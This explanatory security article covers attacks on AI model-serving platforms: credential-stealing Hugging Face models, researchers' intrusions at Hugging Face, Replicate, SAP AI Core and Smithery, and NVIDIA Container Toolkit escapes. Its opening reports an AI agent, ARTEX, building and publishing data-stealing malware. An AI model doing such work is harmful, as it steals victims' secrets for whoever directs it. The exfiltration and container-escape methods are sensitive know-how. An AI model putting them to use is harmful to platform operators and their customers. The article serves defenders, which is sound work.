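In November 2026 the software security company JFrog found malicious models that sent stolen data out through Hugging Face, the service that hosted them. Serving containers can load model repositories like these, although the repositories are not container images themselves.

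According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a news site's summary of the research, a new account published a fake small language model on November 24. The model's Python files ran when anyone loaded it with trust_remote_code on. Two pickle files carried the same code, although recent versions of PyTorch block those by default. The code collected its environment variables, those of the container's first process, and any Kubernetes service account token. It saved the results as a new file in the attacker's Hugging Face repository through the normal upload interface, with a write token included in the code.

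The attacker's own machine was the first to run the code. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code sent out secrets, including an OpenAI key and a database password, from the system that had built it, an AI agent called ARTEX running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Five hours later, the same account published a second model, which had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. Its code looked for model folders and for database and message queue settings, apparently those of one particular model-serving platform.

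Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. The agent's own keys did arrive, so the route works, but JFrog found no stolen data from a real victim. JFrog also could not identify the person directing the agent.

Attackers had already used Hugging Face in this way. In April 2026, *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*, by another JFrog researcher (Satou, 2026), described a malicious JavaScript package that uploaded stolen files to private Hugging Face datasets. The package got its upload token and instructions from the attackers' own server, so an allowlist containing only Hugging Face would have prevented the upload. The ARTEX models carried their own token and needed no other server, so the same allowlist would have let the data through.

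ThreatRoundup advises operators to let model-loading servers download from Hugging Face but block requests that write to it. This would have stopped the ARTEX upload. A simple firewall can't enforce this rule because it can detect only that encrypted traffic is going to Hugging Face. The operator needs a proxy, a server that forwards the traffic and can decrypt it to tell a download from an upload. It may be easier to copy approved models into the company's own storage, so that the container needs no access to Hugging Face.

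### One hostile image under four settings

Suppose photo-captioner is malicious and its code tries to collect everything it can for its publisher. The company runs it behind a public website, where visitors upload a photo and get a caption. The container has a Hugging Face token, left over from testing, in an environment variable. The company's cloud project also holds a bucket of customer invoices unrelated to captioning.

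The container can read every bucket in the project under the broad identity, but only the folder that holds the captioning model under the narrow one. It can connect to any address if egress is open. If egress is closed, it can't connect to anything beyond its own machine, but it can still query the metadata service.

| Identity | Open egress | Closed egress |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | All invoices and other stored files, the Hugging Face token, and every photo from then on | The identity's credentials and the Hugging Face token can leave in captions; with the credentials the publisher can copy the invoices from outside |
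| Narrow | The Hugging Face token, the captioning model, and every photo from then on | The Hugging Face token and the narrow credentials can leave in captions; photos can leave only very slowly |

If the container has an identity with broad permissions and unrestricted outbound network access, the code copies the invoices straight to the publisher's server and sends each new photo as it arrives. The theft could take minutes, and the company would need good network logs to notice it.

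Blocking outbound traffic does not by itself protect the invoices if the container keeps its broad identity. The code can no longer reach the storage service, but the publisher can upload to the website a picture that the code recognises. The server can then return the identity's credentials to the publisher instead of a caption, while other visitors still get normal captions. A token is short enough to fit in a few captions. The publisher can then download the invoices from another computer, unless the company has told its cloud provider to refuse those credentials from outside addresses.

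The narrow identity protects the invoices even with open egress, because no credential in the container grants access to them. It doesn't protect the visitors' photos, because the container has to read each photo to caption it and can then send a copy out over the open network.

With both limits in place, the publisher can receive data only through the captions. Sending one two-megabyte photo would take about 9,000 captions of 300 characters each. The Hugging Face token would fit in one caption, so the company should remove the token. If the company also blocks the metadata service, the code has no credentials left to steal. It can still read every photo and send the publisher a few words about each one.

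## What did researchers reach by uploading hostile containers?

In the photo-captioner example, the victim was the company that ran the hostile image. A hostile customer could also attack a model-serving platform and its other tenants. Security researchers have tested this by signing up as ordinary customers, uploading their own model or container, and seeing what they could reach from inside it.

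Wiz carried out the best-known tests. Its researchers spent about a year testing Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core and got into all three, according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024).

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face's Inference API lets visitors try a model on the company's website, and the model runs on Hugging Face's own machines. Wiz researchers hid code in the pickle weights of a copy of GPT-2, a small, older language model from OpenAI. They uploaded the copy as a private model and requested a prediction. When Hugging Face's server loaded the weights, the hidden code ran.

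Hugging Face already scanned pickle files and labelled the dangerous ones, but it still ran the labelled models because many of its users depended on the format. The researchers also made a version that answered ordinary questions normally but executed a command when a question contained a chosen keyword. They supplied only a weights file, and Hugging Face provided the container and server, but the file still let them run their own code on the platform, as a hostile image would have.

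The code ran in a Kubernetes pod on EKS, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. From there it could reach the node's metadata service, which returned the node's cloud credentials. Amazon lets a node exchange those credentials for a Kubernetes token, but the exchange requires the cluster's name. The researchers tried to guess the name a few times and failed. They then noticed that the node's role could list the company's virtual machines, which Amazon allows by default, and that a label on those machines contained the cluster's name.

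The token gave the researchers the rights of a node. They listed the pods in the cluster and read secrets, including those of their own pod, which they say would have let an attacker move to other parts of the cluster. In a short summary, Wiz says this route gave access to other customers' models, Spaces and datasets.

The container requested the machine's credentials over the network and received them. Wiz calls this a container escape, but the steps it published don't include breaking the isolation between the container and the host. Strengthening that isolation would have made no difference while the container could still reach the address that supplied the credentials. Wiz recommended the limit of one network hop that Datadog also advises.

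The researchers then turned to Spaces. They first put their code in the Dockerfile's start command. It ran, but they found the environment "quite restrictive and isolated" and abandoned it. They moved the code to a RUN instruction so that it ran during the build.

The build machine had an open connection to an internal registry where Hugging Face stored the finished images. The same registry held other customers' images, and a build had permission to download and overwrite all of them. Wiz reported this access but did not describe replacing anyone's image.

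An attacker who replaced a Space's image in the registry could have waited for the platform to start it. The image would have kept its usual name, and the attacker's code would have received any secrets the owner had stored in the Space's settings. Isolation between running Spaces would not have prevented this, because the platform itself would have launched the hostile image instead of the owner's. Wiz advised Hugging Face to require a login even for internal registries. Starting each image by the digest recorded at the end of its build would also have helped.

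In April 2024, Hugging Face published its own account alongside Wiz's. It said it had resolved all the issues, but gave no dates, and that it had more strictly separated the areas where models run from the rest of its systems. It considered banning pickle files but decided for the time being to use scans and warnings and promote Safetensors instead. It also announced that it had started using Wiz's products to look for weaknesses in its cloud systems.

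After the intrusion of July 2026, which began with a hostile dataset, Hugging Face checked its container images and found no tampering.

### Replicate

Replicate's platform was better defended against code running inside it. When Wiz uploaded a malicious Cog image and requested a prediction, the image's code ran as root, but only within the container. The pod had no special rights over the node, so the researchers could not easily escape to the node, and the pod had no service account for them to misuse.

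The weakness was in the network. Linux separates containers with namespaces, each of which gives a group of processes its own view of one resource, such as running programs or network connections. The researchers' container could not see the processes of director, the trusted helper beside it, but the two shared a network namespace, as all containers in a pod do. Wiz says development teams are often unaware of this.

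The container also had two Linux capabilities, NET_RAW and NET_ADMIN, which each grant part of the administrator's power. With them, the researchers could record traffic on the shared network. Director's connection to the request queue in Redis was unencrypted, so they could read everything sent over it.

Read access did not let the researchers control the queue. Redis required a password for new connections, and they could not find it in their pod. Instead, they inserted their own commands into a connection that director had already opened and logged in to, and Redis accepted the commands. The attack worked even though director's password stayed secret, as Replicate intended.

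The researchers used a second account of their own to show that one customer could interfere with another. They took that account's request out of the queue, changed the web address where the platform sends progress notifications, and put the request back. The notifications then went to the researchers' server, which received the account's input and then the model's output. The researchers also showed that they could alter the output. An attacker could have used other customers' requests to read private prompts, query private models or falsify answers.

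Replicate's account, by nickstenning and colleagues, agrees with Wiz's on how the attack worked and explains the mistake behind it. The attack was possible only because the model container had raw access to the network it shared with director and director's traffic was unencrypted. Replicate already knew it should encrypt this traffic, but it believed the containers' network isolation gave it time to do so. It had missed that the model and director shared a network.

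Wiz reported the flaw to Replicate in January 2024. Replicate started working on encryption, but Wiz advised it to remove the raw network access first. On 2 February, less than 24 hours after that advice and just over two weeks after the first report, Replicate removed both capabilities from every model container, which was enough to stop the attack. Replicate has encrypted all internal traffic from model pods since 20 February. Both companies published their accounts in May.

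Replicate found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw. That is only partly reassuring, because the injected commands reached Redis over director's own connection and may have looked the same as director's commands in the queue's records.

Replicate did not mention any change to the queue itself, which many customers shared. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes a later container escape that gave the researchers access to the central queue again and also worked at DigitalOcean.

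### SAP AI Core

The German company SAP makes software that large businesses use to manage accounts, stock and staff. Its AI Core service lets those businesses train and run models on their own data, and customers give it keys to their data storage. Wiz's *SAPwned*, published on 17 July 2024, describes how an ordinary customer could have taken over the whole service.

The researchers had an account with basic permissions. SAP's platform used their workflow file to create a pod that ran their code, as the service is meant to do. At first, two defences limited what the code could do. An admission controller, which checks each pod's settings before the cluster accepts it, refused the dangerous options they tried, such as running as root. A sidecar running Istio, an open-source tool for managing network traffic, stopped the pod from exploring SAP's internal network.

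The admission controller did not block two settings. One let the researchers' container share a process namespace with the sidecar, which gave them a token for Istio's central server. The other let them choose any user ID except root's, including the one Istio used. Istio exempts its own traffic from its rules, so a container running under that ID had no network limits.

Once on the internal network, the researchers found that several services there did not ask who they were.

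| Internal service | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Loki, which stores logs | Its settings, available on request, included AWS keys that opened an archive of logs from SAP's services and customers' pods |
| Six shared file systems | No login; they held code and training data in folders named by customer ID |
| The server of Helm, a tool that installs software on a cluster | No login; it returned keys for reading and changing SAP's internal images and software packages |
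| The same Helm server, used to install something | It accepted the researchers' package, which started a pod with full administrator rights over the cluster |

As administrators of the cluster, the researchers could read the secrets that customers had stored in the service. They tested this on their own account's secrets, which included keys for Amazon's cloud, SAP's HANA database and Docker Hub, and read them all in plain text. They also found an SAP key that could read and change images in a registry on Google's cloud.

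Attackers could have reached much further at SAP than at Replicate, taking keys to customers' accounts at other companies rather than only reading requests and answers passing through the platform. Customers would have had to replace those keys themselves, even if SAP fully repaired its own cluster.

Wiz reported the flaws on 25 January 2024. On 16 February SAP fixed the first one and replaced the exposed secrets. On 28 February the researchers got around that fix with two new flaws, and SAP finished fixing everything on 15 May. Wiz says its main obstacle was the network filter, and that stronger protection on the services behind it would have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident. The failure of the first fix supports this, because a platform that relies on one barrier is exposed if any hole in it remains. SAP has acknowledged the flaws on its website, and Wiz says no customer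 data was compromised.

### A free trial account

*Beyond Prompt Injection* describes a test by Praetorian, a firm that companies hire to attack their systems. Its team registered a free trial account on an unnamed platform that trains and deploys models, and tried to find out what a stranger could do with only that account.

The team deployed a model that accepted a web address as part of a request, downloaded the code at that address and ran it inside the model's container. To the platform, this looked like a model processing an input. Inspecting the uploaded model would have revealed the instruction to download and run code, but not the code itself, because the team chose that later.

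The team then installed remote-control software in the container and found that it could reach the provider's internal services and databases. Praetorian says an attacker could have stolen data from them, or installed more software on the provider's systems that would remain after the trial account was closed, but it doesn't claim to have done either.

Praetorian does not date the test or mention a fix. Because it does not name the provider, outsiders cannot check its account or learn whether the problem still exists. Still, the method is similar to Wiz's, and leaving a route to the internal network open is the same kind of mistake that SAP made behind its filter.

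### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The findings at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP date from early 2024. The companies have fixed the flaws, so the findings don't show how those platforms are defended now. Researchers have since found similar mistakes at other services.

In June 2025, GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, tested Smithery. Smithery hosts small servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools such as search engines and databases. Smithery built these servers, which aren't models, much as Hugging Face builds Spaces, by turning a customer's code and Dockerfile into an image on its own machine.

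One setting in the customer's project names the folder to copy into the build. Smithery did not check that this folder was inside the project, so the researchers could name one outside it and receive the contents of the builder's home folder. These included a login token for a registry belonging to Fly.io, the company whose machines Smithery used.

Fly.io uses the same type of token for its image registry and for controlling machines, and Smithery's token had permission to do both. It covered 3,243 applications, most of them customers' servers, and allowed the researchers to run commands on them as root. They recorded incoming traffic on one server and found a client's key for a search service. GitGuardian reported the problem on 13 June 2025. Smithery replaced the token the next day and completed the fix on 15 June.

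A different weakness in Google's Vertex AI let an attacker reach a victim's container without an account in the victim's project. In the Unit 42 report *Pickle in the Middle*, Hadad (2026) traced it to Google's Python toolkit for uploading models. Unless the customer chose a storage bucket, the toolkit used one named after the customer's project ID and region. If a bucket with that name already existed, the toolkit did not check who owned it.

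Bucket names are unique across Google's cloud, so an attacker who knew the project ID could create the bucket first. In the test, the victim's toolkit uploaded a model to the attacker's bucket. A program the attacker had set up there replaced the file after 1.4 seconds, and Google's service fetched the replacement about a second later. The model was a pickle file, so the attacker's code ran when the victim deployed it. The victim had used Google's own serving image, which contained nothing malicious.

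The code took the serving container's credentials from the metadata service. With them, it could read the files of other models the victim had deployed and list the datasets and tables in the victim's BigQuery database. In 2024 Unit 42 had used the same Google account to copy every deployed model in a project, and said that Google had fixed the flaw. Hadad's test shows that the account could still read more than one model's files in 2026. Hadad reported the new problem on 5 March 2026. Google added a random element to the bucket's name on 31 March and a check of who owns the bucket on 15 April. Customers have to update their copy of the toolkit to get these changes.

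Microsoft's Azure Container Instances rents out single containers, including ones with GPUs. *Lost in Normalization* (Black Hat, 2026), a conference talk abstract, describes an attack that started from one such container. A misconfiguration exposed the image of an internal program, and the researchers found two previously unknown flaws in it. They used these flaws to steal other customers' credentials for private registries, and then gained write access to a registry that the service itself used in production.

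### What the tests had in common

The table compares the tests for which the researchers published the individual steps.

| Test | What held | What failed | What it exposed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face inference (Wiz) | Nothing that stopped the test | Pods could reach the metadata service | Secrets in the cluster | By April 2024 |
| Hugging Face Spaces (Wiz) | Limits on the running container | Builds could write to a shared registry | Every image in that registry | By April 2024 |
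| Replicate (Wiz) | The node, the cluster's controls and the queue's password | A shared network with unencrypted traffic | Other customers' requests and answers | 2 February 2024, with encryption from 20 February |
| SAP AI Core (Wiz) | The ban on root | Two pod settings, and internal services without logins | Customers' files and cloud keys, and the whole cluster | 15 May 2024 |
| Unnamed platform (Praetorian) | Nothing reported | An open route to the internal network | Internal services and databases | Not stated |
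| Smithery (GitGuardian) | Nothing reported | An unchecked build setting and a token with too many rights | More than 3,000 hosted applications | 15 June 2025 |
| Google Vertex AI (Hadad) | No reported access to other customers' models | An unchecked bucket and a broad default identity | The victim's other models | 15 April 2026 |

None of these attacks needed a flaw in the Linux kernel, the shared core of the operating system that keeps containers apart. The researchers used connections, tokens and permissions that the platforms had left within their reach. Several platforms isolated the running container securely, but the researchers still found something valuable inside the isolated area.

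In two cases, researchers reached the platform's own helper program. Replicate ran its helper, director, as a sidecar in the same pod as the customer's model, and SAP did the same with its traffic filter. This is convenient because a sidecar starts and stops with the container it serves, but it also puts the helper within reach of the customer's code. Replicate's helper had a logged-in connection to a queue with many customers' requests, and SAP's had a token and an exemption from the rules it enforced. A helper of this kind needs to be safe against the container beside it or run somewhere else.

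The internal network was a weak point at SAP and on the platform that Praetorian tested. Engineers had apparently assumed that anyone who could connect to an internal service was entitled to use it. That is a poor assumption on a platform that runs strangers' code, though it may be reasonable in a company where only employees' programs run on the network.

Building an image was also riskier than running it. At Hugging Face, the same researchers made no progress through the start command but reached the registry from the build. At Smithery, the build exposed the token. Builds normally download packages and store their results, so they tend to have more network access and more credentials than running containers. They also last only a few minutes, which may be why companies pay less attention to them.

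Most of the cases involved registries. *Push-Pull-Pwn* (Ben-Sasson, 2026), a talk by one of the Wiz researchers, names Alibaba Cloud, IBM Cloud, SAP, Hugging Face and Azure as companies where the team used central registries to get from one environment to another. A company's production systems, test systems and developers' computers often fetch images from the same registry, so an attacker who can overwrite an image there can get code onto machines that have no network connection to their container. Google's registry was better protected. With the identity it stole in March 2026, Unit 42 could also see private images it had not known about, but it could not change the production ones.

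A platform that copied any single fix in the table would have remained open to most of the other attacks. Blocking the metadata service would have stopped the Inference API attack but would not have protected the registry behind Spaces. Encrypting director's traffic would have protected Replicate's queue, but not SAP's file systems, which were open to anyone.

### How strong is the evidence?

The researchers carried out these attacks, which proves they were possible. The providers' responses also support the researchers' accounts. Replicate published its own explanation, which matches Wiz's in every important respect, SAP acknowledged the flaws, and Google's changes to its toolkit are visible in its public code. Praetorian's account is the weakest because no provider has confirmed it.

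The tests can't show how common such flaws are. Wiz succeeded on all three platforms, but it chose them, and researchers rarely write about tests that find nothing. Nobody has published a list of all the platforms tested, including those that withstood the attack, so we can't work out a failure rate. The tested services are also a small part of the market, and several were run by young companies growing very quickly.

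The testers also have something to sell. Wiz, GitGuardian and Unit 42's parent company make security products, and Praetorian sells tests like the one it described. TechTarget quotes Wiz's co-founder, Ami Luttwak, as saying that containers are not a strong enough barrier between customers. That claim is likely to encourage people to buy cloud security products. The table gives it some support, but most of the failures listed there were errors in permissions and network design, which would have been just as dangerous with a stronger barrier.

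Commercial interest may have more effect on how the testers describe what they reached. Hillai Ben-Sasson of Wiz told TechTarget that "we accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts". Wiz is more careful in its written reports, which state that no customer data was compromised at Replicate or SAP, and the Replicate demonstration altered only a request from the researchers' own account. Both accounts can be true if "accessed" means that the researchers reached places where they could have opened the files. At SAP, for instance, they listed folders belonging to many customers. The written reports are the better guide to what happened, though Ben-Sasson's statement gives a better idea of what a thief could have done.

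These results are a poor basis for ranking platforms. Researchers publicly exposed flaws at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP, which then had expert help fixing them. From outside, customers can't distinguish a rival that is untested, or that passed a private test, from one that is vulnerable. They can learn more by asking a provider whether builds can write to a shared registry, what else runs in the customer's pod, and when an outsider last tried to get from one customer's container to another's.

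## Why does GPU access weaken container isolation?

Wiz tested Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP without having to break the barrier between container and host. During those tests, its researchers noticed that AI providers often run several customers' containers on one GPU. They began to study whether the shared GPU could leak one customer's data to another, but set this aside when they found that the software connecting containers to GPUs let an image break through the barrier to the host.

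### What a GPU container needs from its host

An ordinary container can run with only the files in its image and the host's Linux kernel. A program that uses an Nvidia GPU also needs Nvidia's driver, which consists of a part that runs in the host's kernel and controls the GPU, and a set of libraries that programs call. The version of the libraries has to match the kernel part. An image's author can't know which driver version the host will have, so the image usually omits these libraries and the host adds them when it creates the container. The container also needs the device files through which programs communicate with the GPU.

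The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, a set of open-source tools, does this work and comes preinstalled on many AI platforms. On Kubernetes, a companion program called the GPU Operator installs it on every machine with a GPU.

Wiz describes the steps on a machine that runs Docker. When someone starts a container, the toolkit adds a hook to the container's definition and passes the definition to runC, the standard program for creating Linux containers. runC gives the container its own view of files and processes, then calls the hook. The hook mounts the driver's libraries, tools and devices into the container, so they appear there without being copied. runC then applies the remaining security limits and launches the image's start command.

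This arrangement is risky because the hook has administrator rights on the host and works in a file system whose contents the image's author chose, before some of the usual restrictions are in force. If the image's files or settings can make the hook act unsafely, the image's author can attack the host before any program in the image starts. Replacing the start command therefore does not prevent such an attack.

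### A path that changed after the check

Wiz reported the first of these flaws to Nvidia on 1 September 2024. Nvidia announced it on 26 September and released a fix in version 1.16.2 of the toolkit. The flaw is listed as CVE-2024-0132 in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, and has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10, according to The Hacker News, a security news site.

The flaw was in a feature for backward compatibility. Some images carry their own copies of libraries for CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on GPUs. The toolkit searched one folder in the image for these copies and mounted each one where programs would look for it. The source and destination were both supposed to be inside the container, but the toolkit mounted the files from the host, where a wrong path could lead to any file on the machine.

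Nvidia's programmers had anticipated part of this danger. An image can contain symbolic links, which redirect a program to another path, and a link might lead out of the container. Before mounting any libraries, the toolkit therefore found the real location of each one and checked that it was inside the container. It then mounted them one by one.

The toolkit did not account for the fact that each mount can change the file system. In Wiz's attack, the first mount replaced the folder that held the next library. That library's path had led to a harmless file during the check, but now it led to a symbolic link out of the container. Linux followed the link, so the toolkit mounted the host's entire file system inside the attacker's container.

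Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. To exploit one, attackers often have to make a change in the fraction of a second between the check and the use, and they may fail many times. Wiz's image avoided this problem because the toolkit's own first step made the change.

The container could read the host's files but not write to them. Read access alone was serious, since those files may include passwords and other customers' data. The researchers also used this access to take full control of the host. Docker accepts commands through a socket, a connection point that looks like a file, and Linux lets programs send messages through a socket even where they can't write files. The researchers used the socket to make the host's Docker start another container with full rights over the machine.

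Nvidia's security team then discovered that the first patch had not completely fixed the vulnerability. Nvidia tracked the remaining flaw as CVE-2025-23359, with a severity of 8.3, and fixed it in version 1.17.4. Because the first fix was incomplete, Wiz withheld the technical details until February 2025. Even operators who installed the September update immediately were still vulnerable until the second one.

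The original flaw affected containers started through Docker and through containerd and CRI-O, the two most common runtimes on Kubernetes. It also affected gVisor, a stronger sandbox made by Google, though Wiz found that taking over the host from there needed adjustments. Systems that used the newer Container Device Interface (CDI) were safe because they never ran the vulnerable code. CDI instead uses a description on the host that lists the devices and libraries a container should receive.

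### Settings that a host program took from the image

Nir Ohfeld and Shir Tamari of Wiz demonstrated another escape on 17 May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays researchers for working attacks. They won $30,000, according to the organiser Zero Day Initiative's results page, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025). Nvidia published the flaw as CVE-2025-23266 on 15 July, and Wiz explained it two days later. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes the flaw, which has a severity score of 9.0.

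Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* traces this flaw to the kind of hook Nvidia used for its compatibility feature. Under the Open Container Initiative's rules, a "prestart" hook runs in a clean environment, but a "createContainer" hook receives the container's environment variables, including those set in the image, unless the hook's developer prevents it. Nvidia used a "createContainer" hook and did not block these variables.

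An image's author could set environment variables that the NVIDIA Container Toolkit's hook inherited. One Linux variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes a program load an extra library when it starts, and the library's code then has all the program's rights. The hook also used the container's root directory as its working directory, so it could load such a library straight from the image. An image could therefore run its author's code on the host as root. Wiz demonstrated this with a three-line Dockerfile and one small library.

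Operators who could not update immediately could disable the compatibility hook in the toolkit's settings. Switching to CDI, which had avoided the 2024 flaw, did not help. In versions before 1.17.5, the new flaw affected only CDI users, so operators who had switched to CDI because of the first announcement could have made themselves vulnerable.

An engineer who inspected images as described for photo-captioner would have had a fair chance of catching this attack, because a legitimate model server rarely needs to force an extra library into every program. The 2024 attack was harder to spot because its traces were a few odd links in a folder of Nvidia libraries, where hardly anyone had a reason to look before the announcement.

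### How many systems were at risk?

Wiz estimated that the 2025 flaw could affect 37% of cloud environments. SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw* reports that the estimate came from an analysis of more than 100,000 public cloud environments. Wiz's figure for the 2024 flaw was over 35%.

An environment in these figures is probably everything that one organisation runs in a cloud, so a single neglected test machine could be enough for it to be counted. Each flaw affected almost every version of the toolkit that existed when Nvidia announced it, so both figures mostly measure how many organisations use the toolkit, which is probably why they are close.

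The estimates don't show how many of those organisations run images from strangers, which matters more. A company that builds all its own images is in little danger from either flaw unless someone tampers with one of them, but a platform that accepts customers' images could be attacked by any customer. Wiz points out that a machine is at risk even if it can't be reached from the internet, because the attack arrives inside the image. A researcher who tries out a stranger's image on a workstation could lose control of the whole machine.

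After an escape, the code can look for credentials on the host, including those of other containers, so the company that ran photo-captioner would lose much of the protection that a narrow identity gave it. Limits on outgoing traffic would still work only if a device outside the machine enforced them, because an administrator of the host can change any rule the host applies.

### The same escape on three platforms

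Wiz also tried the 2024 flaw on commercial services by uploading containers as a customer. According to Wiz, all the major AI platforms it tested were vulnerable. Conference Intel's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, a summary of a talk by the researchers, puts the number of providers at more than ten. The talk compared three of them. Because the same team used the same flaw each time, the comparison is a kind of natural experiment on how well a platform's design protects it after a container escape.

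The researchers escaped from their container on Microsoft's Azure Container Instances but reached no other customer's data. This was probably because Azure ran each customer's container on a virtual machine dedicated to that customer, a design that Unit 42's *Finding Azurescape* had described in 2021. When Unit 42's researchers escaped from a container there, they found no other customer's container on the node, and their attempts to contact neighbouring nodes timed out, probably because of a firewall. Unit 42 says that platforms of this type are designed on the assumption that some containers will break out, and rely on the virtual machine to contain them.

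That design had nonetheless failed in 2021. Whenever a customer ran a command inside a container through Azure, an internal service sent the request to the customer's node along with the service's own Kubernetes token. Anyone holding the token could run commands in any pod of the cluster. Unit 42's researchers captured it on the node they had taken over and used it to become administrators of a cluster with about 100 customer pods. Microsoft stopped sending the token and later closed a second route to administrator access.

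Microsoft promises in *What is Azure Container Instances?* that the service isolates an application in a container as well as a virtual machine would. Wiz's result is consistent with this, but Unit 42's description predates the test by some years, and Microsoft was already moving the service to a different kind of cluster when Unit 42 wrote it.

After Wiz's first attack, Replicate encrypted its internal traffic, but this did not stop someone who could read the host's files. According to Ben-Sasson and Riancho's slides, the researchers searched the host, starting with the folder where Linux keeps information about running programs, and found the central Redis queue's password, which they had failed to find in the first test. With it, they could again have read other customers' prompts and predictions or interfered with requests.

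Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) say in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that this time their movement through the platform alerted Replicate's security team. Conference Intel calls the exposure limited, which is true mainly by comparison with what happened at DigitalOcean. Early detection also cuts a researcher's test short, so the outcome may understate what a faster attacker could have taken.

DigitalOcean Paperspace rents out GPUs and hosts models. The researchers found powerful Kubernetes credentials on the host, which they used to list the cluster's 727 nodes and read the stored registry login for a container that seems to have been their own. The credentials also gave access to other customers' models, source code and secrets. The researchers call this a complete takeover of the service.

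| Platform | What the escaped code found on the host | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Container Instances | Nothing that gave access to other customers | No access to other customers' data |
| Replicate | The password to a queue that many customers shared | Access to prompts and predictions; the security team noticed |
| DigitalOcean Paperspace | Kubernetes credentials that worked across the cluster | Access to models, source code and customers' secrets |

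The talk's description for a later conference, SecTor (*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, 2025), attributes the different outcomes to the services' designs and security practices. The three cases support this and also suggest that no single practice would have suited all three.

Paperspace could have limited the damage by weakening the credentials on the node. Kubernetes can restrict a node to the secrets of the pods that run on it. With that limit, the researchers could have reached other customers on the same machine but not those on hundreds of others. The same restriction would have done little for Replicate, because its helper program, director, legitimately needed to reach the queue, so the password had to be somewhere on the host. The password was useful to an attacker because many customers shared one queue. Separate queues, or a password that opened only one customer's requests,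 would have made it nearly useless to steal.

Giving each customer a separate machine removes the risk to other customers on the same node, but as the 2021 token shows, it protects the rest of the platform only if no credentials on that machine work elsewhere. It is also expensive, because customers on separate machines can't share a GPU.

Three services are a small sample, and the researchers presumably picked them from the ten or more for their contrast, so the comparison can't show how often a typical platform would contain an escape. It does show that a platform in late 2024 could contain an escape through a flaw its engineers didn't know about.

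### The driver is another way in

Programs in a container with GPU access send requests to the part of the GPU driver that runs in the host's kernel. This code is large and complex, and a bug in it can give an attacker control of the host even if the toolkit is up to date.

Valentina Palmiotti and Samuel Lovejoy of IBM's X-Force team found such a mistake. According to Conference Intel's *CUDA de Grâce*, a summary of their 2025 talk, two operations in the driver could collide and release the same memory twice. They turned this into a reliable attack, used it in a live Azure AI environment, and gained control of the host from inside a container. This was a different service from the one that had contained Wiz's escape, so the security of one GPU product is not a reliable guide to the security of a cloud company's others.

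Flaws in the toolkit and flaws in the driver call for different precautions. An image can exploit the toolkit without running a program, but the driver attack needs code in a running container. That code could come from the image, from a pickle file that the server loads, or from an intruder who exploited a flaw in the server, so even a company that trusts its image completely has reason to update the driver.

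Researchers have also attacked the isolation between programs inside the GPU. *PAGE404* (October 2026) describes an attack that breaks this isolation through page migration, which moves blocks of memory from one place to another. The attack matters most to platforms that divide one GPU among several customers, and updates to the toolkit would not address it.

### New flaws in 2026

Childs (2026) reports in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* that a researcher from IBM's X-Force exploited the toolkit again at the contest on 14 May 2026, using a single bug and winning $50,000. Another team, Interrupt Labs, tried but ran out of time.

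Nvidia's next serious flaw, CVE-2026-24260, became public on 1 July and affects every version through 1.19.0. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes it as another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw that could let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges, and gives it a preliminary severity of 8.5. Childs does not identify the bug from the contest, so it is unclear whether the two are the same.

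| Flaw | What went wrong | Public since | Severity | Fixed in toolkit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | The toolkit checked paths, then changed the file system before using them | 26 September 2024 | 9.0 | 1.16.2, incompletely |
| CVE-2025-23359 | The first fix left a way around it | February 2025 | 8.3 | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | A host program accepted the image's environment variables | 15 July 2025 | 9.0 | 1.17.8 |
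| CVE-2026-24260 | Another gap between a check and a use | 1 July 2026 | 8.5 | 1.19.1 |

The bug-bounty site huntr lists several further claims of container escapes through the toolkit from March to May 2026, some of them in the CDI hooks. It marks the claims as pending or as duplicates of earlier reports (huntr, *nvidia-container-toolkit*). Nobody has publicly confirmed the pending ones, but more confirmed escapes may follow, since several people were evidently searching the same code for the same kind of mistake.

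The problem recurs because, as *Bulkhead* (2026) explains, an image can use symbolic links to redirect work that the host does on a container's behalf, and developers of add-ons such as Nvidia's may overlook the checks that prevent this. The paper proposes an automated system that uses a language model to find and repair such mistakes, but argues that complete protection would require redesigning container isolation in the kernel.

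GPU access adds the toolkit and the driver to the software that must work perfectly to keep a container isolated, which already includes runC and the Linux kernel. Velasco's *Alarming runC Flaws Enable Hackers To Exploit Docker Containers For Root Access* describes three runC flaws, two of which also relied on misdirected mounts. Every container host that uses runC has that risk, with or without a GPU. The security company Depthfirst counted 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published in 2026 by the autumn, according to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*. Cybernews also reports a kernel flaw, found by an AI system and patched in July, that an attacker can use only with network administration rights. Replicate removed those rights from its model containers in 2024.

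Patches for the toolkit reach machines at different speeds. Amazon released the fix for CVE-2026-24260 to users of its Linux system on 20 July 2026, nearly three weeks after the announcement, according to AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-297* (2026). Red Hat ships the corrected version for its two latest systems and lists no workaround it considers practical, so its customers have to update. Cybersecurity Help's *SUSE update for libnvidia-container* (2026) records a February 2026 update that addressed CVE-2024-0132 almost seventeen months after Nvidia's first patch, though it may have covered only some of SUSE's products.

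OffSeq's tracking page *CVE-2026-24260* showed no reports of attackers using the newest flaw as of 13 November 2026. This is mildly encouraging, but few organisations would be able to detect such an attack, because the escape happens in the second or two while the host prepares the container, before the programs that monitor running containers have much to observe.

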